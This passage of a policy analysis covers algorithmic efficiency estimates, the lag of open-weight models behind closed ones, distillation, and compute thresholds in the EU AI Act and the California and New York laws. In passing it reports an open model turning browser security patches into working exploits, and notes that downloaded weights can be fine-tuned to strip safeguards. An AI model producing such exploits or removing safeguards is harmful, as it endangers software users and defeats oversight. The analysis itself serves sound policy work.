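Here k is how much the score rises with more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, the researchers compared models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same recipe. They then calculated b for every model and measured how fast b rose among the best ones. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

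The estimate of k is weak because only three model families, all from Meta's Llama series, had enough data, with four models in each. The first two families give rates of 5 and 4 times a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20. Extra compute raised scores less in Llama 3.1, so more of the industry's progress counts as coming from better methods. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the difference and put the full range at 1 to 50 times a year. At a rate of 1, algorithms don't shorten the wait for the $1 million project, which is again 17.8 years.

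*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match a capability falls once another developer has reached it. The researcher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on another composite of benchmarks, then fitted a line at each score level through the models that set new records for low training compute. The median slope is a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold.

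This method needs fewer assumptions, but single models can distort it. At one score level, the compute requirement appears to fall 30,000-fold a year. The trend line for that score starts with Grok-3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less compute. The gap between the two models is too large to be a week's progress in algorithms.

In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic blamed the high result on Grok-3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The researcher removed both models and still got estimates of 16× and 44× per year. The critic accepted this but noted that developers increasingly train for the benchmarks, which also makes catching up look faster. For the next year, the researcher predicted a 20-fold fall and the critic a similar 13-fold fall. Ho and colleagues had tried much the same method in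 an appendix and found a median of about 10× per year, so the disagreement is smaller than the headline figures suggest.

The estimates of 3 and 60 differ partly because they include different things. The threefold figure excludes improvements after pre-training, such as reasoning, and Ho and colleagues tried to leave out distilled models. The MIRI analysis includes both, which makes it more relevant to an open developer, who can use any method or data that other developers' models have made available.

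*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three sources that put algorithmic progress at 3 to 4 times a year. They are weaker support than they seem, because one is a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and another is based on the falling price of running models, not the compute needed to train them.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares the published estimates and gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The table applies the main figures to the $1 million project, assuming the cost of computation halves every 2.5 years.

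| Source | Fall in compute needed per year | Time for a tenfold fall | Wait to match today's 10^26 FLOP model with $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study, pre-training only | 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times | 1 year | 1.9 years |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 10 months | 1.6 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 7 months | 1.1 years |

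A small project may not get the full benefit of efficiency gains. In experiments described by Epoch AI, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If efficiency gains keep growing with scale, large developers benefit more from them than small ones. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so applying them to a training run of 10^25 means extrapolating across a 10-million-fold increase in compute.

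Better data probably explains much of the rest. If efficiency had grown tenfold each year, it would have risen a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and Epoch AI doubts that changes in model design could account for that. Developers now filter their training text heavily and use other models to write some of it, which can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the compute.

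### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that better efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given capability. The performance effect is that every developer gets more from its existing compute, so the largest ones usually reach new capabilities first.

Suppose one developer trains with 10^25 FLOP and another with 10^26, and efficiency triples. The smaller developer can now train models that used to take 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the larger one can train models that used to take 3 × 10^26. The smaller developer gains new capabilities, but the larger one still has ten times as much effective compute.

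That tenfold gap can be converted into time. Researchers call training compute multiplied by efficiency "effective compute". If the compute of frontier runs grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold, and a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is

log 10 / log 12 ≈ 0.93 years

behind, or about 11 months. If efficiency grows sixfold, the delay is about nine months. Both figures assume that the two developers have equally good methods and that the compute gap stays at ten.

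### The measured lag of open models

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag is much shorter than 11 months, partly because of how it measures the lag. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date when the best closed model was no better. It counts the closed model as no better if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of simulated repetitions. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag grows to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

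The index works by estimating capability and benchmark difficulty together:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that never took the same test if other models' scores link their tests. The published index rescales the results to make them easier to read.

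A single number doesn't show differences between skills. Claude models, for example, do better on coding than their overall score predicts and worse on recognising places from images. Training on tasks that closely resemble public benchmarks also raises C, even if the model gets no better at anything else.

Epoch AI suspects that open developers train their models for benchmarks more than closed developers do, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. By the stricter measure, 8 points correspond to six months, or about three weeks per point, so two points gained this way would make the lag look about six weeks shorter. Epoch AI adds that companies don't always release their best closed models, which also makes the lag look shorter.

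The lag is longer for hacking skills. Epoch AI reported on 16 October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build a working attack, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. AISI estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

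These abilities also show up outside benchmarks. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published by SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that the lag is shrinking. They divide recent history into three eras and choose new benchmarks for each. An open model took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the current era of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six. The researchers conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era.

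Three eras are too few to establish a trend, and a fall from 8.5 months to six is well short of a halving. The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* gives an example in which DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview after only 4.3 months, while Cloutier and colleagues count the match from R1's update in May 2025. Measuring from release dates can distort the lag too, since 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release.

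### Innovation, copying and distillation

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known case of an open developer matching a leader with less compute. Its training took an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of Epoch AI's guess of 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1. In Epoch AI's index from October 2025, the updated R1 scored 139.6 and o1 scored 140.6. But the o1 compute figure is speculative, so the tenfold ratio could be wrong by a large factor.

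In April 2026, Epoch AI examined three ways a developer could make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller developer more than the larger one.

Epoch AI doubts that small developers innovate faster than large ones. Scarce compute encourages frugality, and DeepSeek has produced several well-regarded techniques. But testing ideas takes compute, and leading companies can pay researchers more. Junior scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Large developers have also produced major innovations, including the transformer at Google and the first reasoning models at OpenAI.

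Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, found evidence that many algorithmic advances don't require large amounts of compute. He listed 36 pre-training techniques used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. Researchers could have developed about half of the techniques on eight H100s. However, he counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. Among techniques that needed significant compute, the amount required also grew 2.5-fold a year.

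Copying a leading developer's work can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with about half the compute. Its model scored 80% on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. Several companies also released reasoning models within months of o1. But a copier still has to work out the details and complete its own training run, while the leader keeps advancing. Leaders can also copy others, especially developers who publish their weights.

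Distillation looks more promising, because a small developer can learn from a model that it could never have afforded to train. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1, or roughly 4 billion tokens, to improve smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. For the 32-billion-parameter version, that step took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the European threshold. The results depended on the size of the student:

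| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (maths problems) | GPQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

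The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but less than half on the other two tests. A developer that judged distillation by MATH alone would greatly overestimate how much compute it saves. Epoch AI thinks distillation could reduce the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold.

Outside developers can also collect this data from closed models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax alone may have obtained 100 billion tokens, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. Anthropic and its rivals could respond by restricting their best models to selected customers. A distilled model may also need its own reinforcement learning to reason well on unfamiliar tasks, which takes more compute.

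### Whether a tenfold gap can be closed

Epoch AI concludes that the three approaches together probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage. It stresses that the evidence is limited and that another breakthrough like reasoning could change this conclusion.

The best argument against this conclusion is how well open models already perform. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's leading models, on the benchmarks they chose. They still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, partly because of the software around it, and warn that developers can easily train for public benchmarks. K3 also took a much larger training run than earlier Moonshot models, so its success doesn't show that compute no longer matters.

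If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the measured lag of four to six months means that open models trail the leaders by a factor of 2.3 to 3.5 in effective compute. With a tenth of the leaders' compute, open developers would therefore have to get about three to four times as much from each operation. That fits Epoch AI's estimate for distillation, though benchmark-focused training probably explains part of the difference.

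A developer that wants to lead will probably still need more compute, but one that is content to match the best capabilities of about six months earlier can apparently manage with much less.

### Smaller runs or better models

More efficient training could delay the date when open developers cross a threshold or have little effect on it, depending on what they do with the savings. The table shows projections for a developer that now trains with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming that training efficiency triples each year and the cost of computation halves every 2.5 years.

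| Developer's choice | Yearly change in training compute | Reaches 10^25 FLOP | Reaches 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same capability | Falls threefold | Never | Never |
| Keep the same budget | Grows 1.32-fold | 2.5 years | 10.8 years |
| Keep pace with frontier runs | Grows fourfold | 6 months | 2.2 years |

Between July 2025 and January 2026, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek and OpenAI all released open models that Epoch AI estimates took between 3.0 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, below the European threshold of 10^25. Scores on the index still rose, from about 141 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 to 148 for K2.5. In July 2026, Moonshot released K3, which probably crossed the threshold.

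We can't tell from these figures whether anyone stayed below 10^25 FLOP to avoid the legal duties. No developer is known to have said it did, and a limited budget or a shortage of chips would produce the same pattern. OpenAI could easily have afforded more than the 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP it used for gpt-oss-120b, but it may have wanted a model that was cheap to run.

Competition gives open developers a reason to use more training compute. If everyone's efficiency improves equally, a developer that keeps its compute constant while the leaders increase theirs falls further behind, even though its own models improve. The pressure eases when the leaders improve their models without larger training runs. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 was trained with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about an eighth as much as Grok 4, which came out a month earlier and scored slightly lower on the index.

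### Compute spent after pre-training

Developers now spend more of their compute on reinforcement learning. Generating an answer takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, which adds to the total even if the developer discards the answer. Training on the answer takes another 6.

Public data is too sparse to show how fast developers are increasing the compute they use after the main training run. The MIRI researcher assumed that this later training added less than 10% for most models up to 2025. Epoch AI's figures imply about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, which took 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 3.3 × 10^24 for the V3 model it started from. Moonshot's total rose from 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2 to 4.2 × 10^24 for K2 Thinking four months later. A developer could therefore cross 10^25 FLOP by continuing to train a model that was below the threshold when it was released.

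Higher running costs also offset some of the savings in training. The MIRI analysis compares two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, performed better than Qwen2.5-72B with roughly a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to use because it wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering.

A model with 32 billion active parameters needs about 6.4 × 10^14 FLOP to write a 10,000-token answer. At 100 million such answers a day, it would use 10^25 FLOP in about five months. An open developer can leave much of this work to outside hosts, so its models can use more computation on each answer without a larger training run.

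## What the laws require of open developers and whether the lines will move

An open developer that passes 10^25 FLOP loses its exemptions under the EU's AI Act and has to test its model for large-scale risks. Passing 10^26 FLOP brings duties in California and New York, but these are light for developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less. The European threshold therefore matters more to small developers, and they will reach it sooner. There is also more pressure to change it, because France and Germany want it raised and the act requires the Commission to adjust it as hardware improves.

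### What changes at 10^25 FLOP in Europe

The AI Act puts most duties on a model's "provider", the person or organisation that develops it and places it on the EU market under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning it could seriously harm public health, safety or society on a large scale.

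Below 10^25 FLOP, the duties depend on the licence:

| Duty | Free and open-source licence, below 10^25 | Restricted licence, below 10^25 | Any licence, above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documentation for authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign providers | No | Yes | Yes |
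| Notice to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Model evaluations, including adversarial tests | No | No | Yes |
| Risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Many open-weight licences don't qualify for the exemptions. The Commission rules out licences that forbid commercial use or require large companies to ask for permission. Mistral's research licence and Meta's licence, which has a limit of 700 million users, would not qualify. The Apache 2.0 licence of Switzerland's Apertus should. If the Swiss group's next model crosses 10^25 FLOP, they will have to appoint a representative in the EU, write the documentation and evaluate the model for systemic risk.

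One of the Commission's counting rules favours open developers, because a developer that publishes its synthetic training data doesn't have to count the computation that generated it. The Commission also excludes the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts, so most should know months before the model is finished.

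The provider can contest the presumption in the same notification, under the European Commission's *Article 52*. It must prove that the model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks, for instance with benchmark results well below those of the most advanced models. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission won't accept safeguards as an argument, because it considers them a way to manage the risk, not proof that there is none.

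The Commission doesn't define "the most advanced models" by a fixed level of capability. By mid-2036, when the illustrative $1 million project could first afford 10^25 FLOP, a model of that size would probably be far behind the leaders, so the project would have a good case for release from the extra duties. It would still have to notify the Commission and collect the evidence.

Staying below 10^25 FLOP does not guarantee an exemption either, because the Commission can designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was below the threshold but matched Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index, so a regulator that looked only at compute would have missed it.

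The duties have applied since August 2025. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but not the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models, which took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Models on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has no grace period if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

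Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would ruin a project with a $1 million budget. The European Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers only if those fail, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

### When someone who modifies an open model becomes its provider

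Most people who adapt an open model take on none of these duties. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $18 million at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation.

If the modifier doesn't know and can't estimate the original compute, the Commission uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $4.7 million. If the cost of computation halves every 2.5 years, the $1 million project could afford a modification of that size in about 5.6 years, and would then have to meet the full set of duties for systemic risk. That is nearly four years before it could afford to train a model of 10^25 FLOP from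 scratch.

If modifying a model below the systemic-risk threshold makes a developer a provider, the developer has to document only the changes and the new data. The Commission says few modifications were large enough to do this in 2025, but it expects more as developers use more compute for them.

The one-third rule also leaves a gap just below 10^25 FLOP. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Another developer could add 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10^25. Because that addition is 28% of the original compute, the developer would not normally become the provider, even though the model had crossed the threshold. The same could happen with any original model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could still intervene, because the one-third rule is only indicative and the Commission can designate models itself.

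### California and New York at 10^26 FLOP

California's SB 53 divides developers above 10^26 FLOP by revenue. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

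A smaller frontier developer has far fewer duties. When it releases a model, it must publish a short report with the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. Open developers already put most of this in their model cards. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

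The legislature has amended New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, to follow California's law more closely. The amended act uses the same $500 million revenue test and requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Most of the open developers likely to cross 10^26 FLOP as computation gets cheaper fall below the $500 million revenue threshold, so they would not count as large developers. AI2, for example, has an award worth about $30 million a year. Meta, Google and Alibaba are far above the threshold, and a small laboratory owned by one of them would also count as large.

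Both states count later training, so a developer could release a model below 10^26 FLOP and cross the threshold by continuing to train it. Because California's test is based on the developer's own computing power, someone else who modifies the model would seem to need 10^26 FLOP of their own to become a frontier developer, far more than the EU's one-third rule requires.

The American threshold of 10^26 operations began in federal policy. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report models above it, until President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules from January 2025, used the same number to define "controlled models", as Kumar and Manning describe, but exempted published weights. In May 2025, before most of the framework took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it.

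The state thresholds could also disappear. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so removing the thresholds would take Congress or the courts. If they removed both state laws, no 10^26 threshold would remain in American law unless Congress wrote a new one.

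### Developers abroad and weights that can't be recalled

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Uploading the weights to a public repository for download in the EU counts as placing the model on the market, and the provider is then the developer, not the company that runs the repository. If several organisations train a model together, their coordinator is usually the provider, so a future project like BLOOM would need a coordinator willing to be the provider.

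Volunteer projects may fall outside the act, which covers models that a developer supplies "in the course of a commercial activity", even if they are free. Whether a purely volunteer release meets that test would depend on the details.

A foreign developer can also avoid the duties by clearly excluding the EU from its distribution terms. If a company then builds the model into a product for Europe, that company becomes the provider and has to assess a model it didn't train. The exclusion can't stop people in Europe from obtaining a copy.

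The Commission has begun to use its powers over foreign companies. According to Arab 48, it sent its requests for safety information, including those to Chinese companies, in late August 2026, weeks after those powers began. A company with customers in Europe has a reason to reply. The Commission would find it much harder to collect a fine from a developer with no staff, property or sales in Europe. California and New York would have the same difficulty with a Chinese laboratory that only publishes weights.

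The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer of open weights can delete the official copy and ask repositories to delete theirs, but copies already downloaded will keep working. People who have those copies can fine-tune them to remove the safeguards, and the developer can't force anyone to install a safer version.

Most useful checks on an open model therefore have to happen before its release. The EU's early notice requirement helps with this. If a developer knows at the start of a 90-day training run that it will pass 10^25 FLOP, it should notify the Commission at least 76 days before the run ends. California, by contrast, lets a developer publish its report on release day, when people can already download the weights.

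### Powers and proposals to change the thresholds

The Commission can change the European threshold without a new law from Parliament. Article 51 requires it to adopt a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when algorithmic improvements or "increased hardware efficiency" mean that the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art. Parliament and the member states can object to the act.

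In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany had been pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher known for warning about its risks, was among the experts who supported a revision. The European Commission planned to brief governments that September. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, and the consolidated text it published after the Omnibus of July 2026 kept the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

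After the public consultation on the guidelines, the Commission raised a different threshold, the compute level it had proposed for general-purpose models, to 10^23 FLOP. It had decided that models that non-commercial groups trained only for research were poor examples of what the act should cover.

California's Department of Technology has to review the definitions of "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It can only recommend changes, so moving the 10^26 threshold would take a new law.

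If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, every known open model would fall below it. The illustrative start-up with $10 million would reach the threshold in 2036 instead of 2028, and the $1 million project in 2044 instead of 2036. This delay of 8.3 years is longer than any difference that competing estimates of chip prices are likely to make to the start-up's date.

### A threshold that follows the largest run

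Another option is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning tested a version that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 new qualifying models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. The number of new models above a fixed threshold grows each year.

Such a threshold could cover most of the compute that developers use for training while leaving out most of their models. Models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run accounted for about 90% of the compute used to train notable models in 2023, according to Kumar and Manning's analysis of Epoch AI's data.

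Small open developers would benefit most from a threshold that rises with the largest training run. If the largest run grows fourfold a year and a fixed budget buys 1.32 times as much computation each year, the ratio of the threshold to what that budget can buy roughly triples every year. A project that starts below the threshold would never cross it through cheaper chips alone.

No known open model would qualify today, because none appears to have used a tenth as much compute as Grok 4, which had the largest known training run. But Llama 3.1 405B would have qualified when Meta released it in July 2024. A regulator would have to decide whether a developer's duties for a model continue after others train much larger ones. Llama's weights can still be used to do the same harm as at release, even though newer models are more capable.

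Developers also need to know the threshold before they plan a training run, but the leading companies no longer disclose how much compute they use. A regulator could collect the figures confidentially and announce a new threshold once a year. Even then, one unusually large and inefficient run could raise the threshold enough to exempt many capable models.

Hooker proposes a different moving threshold, set at a percentile of the models released that year. A single giant run would affect this threshold less, but the number of models above it would grow with the number released. She also proposes combining compute with other measures in a risk index.

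### The dispute over compute as a measure of risk

Regulators use compute mainly because developers know it early. A company has to reserve its chips before training begins, while nobody can test a model's dangerous abilities until the model exists. Compute also combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. The Commission calls it an imperfect measure of capability but the most suitable one for now.

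*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) describes compute as the common first test for deciding which models need closer examination. The paper adds that compute is hard to replace because capability is also an imperfect guide to risk, and because estimates of rare catastrophes depend on so many debatable assumptions that they may give a very wide range instead of a clear threshold.

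Compute is useful as a first test because it excludes nearly everyone. Only 12 developers made the models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of those above 10^25 FLOP. Universities and hobbyists were excluded without having to prove that their models were safe.

Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed compute threshold to work. Better data and training methods let small models outperform large ones. Developers can also improve a finished model by having it compute for longer before answering, which adds nothing to its training compute. Some known harms, such as toxic text and the leaking of memorised private data, increase with model size but already appear in models far below either threshold.

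One of her examples is Falcon 180B, which Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed with less than a twentieth of the parameters. The gap in training compute was smaller, since Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. That took roughly 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth of Falcon's total. Compute was a better guide to performance than parameter count, but Falcon still ranked higher on both.

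Under the AI Act, a provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk if the model is weak. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is strong. Designation may come too late for open weights, because if the Commission discovers a dangerous ability only after release, it can impose duties on the developer but can't retrieve the copies.

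Fixed thresholds also become outdated in two ways. Cheaper computation lets developers far behind the frontier cross them, which is a reason to raise the thresholds, while better algorithms let smaller training runs reach a given capability, which is a reason to lower them. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in March 2023 takes about 1.6 × 10^23 in December 2026, costing around $230,000. A single threshold can't exempt small developers and also cover every model with that capability.

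A threshold that rises with the frontier makes sense if a regulator is concerned about new, untested abilities, because the largest runs are the most likely to produce them. But a specific ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, is still dangerous after other models improve. A regulator concerned about that ability would have to test for it directly, including in models well below the compute threshold.

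Regulators could use compute to find out about large models before training ends, then require tests of particular abilities before anyone publishes the weights. Article 51 already lets the Commission supplement the compute threshold with benchmarks, so Europe could move toward this approach without rewriting the act. Smaller models would still need some other trigger for testing, since their developers wouldn't have to notify anyone in advance.
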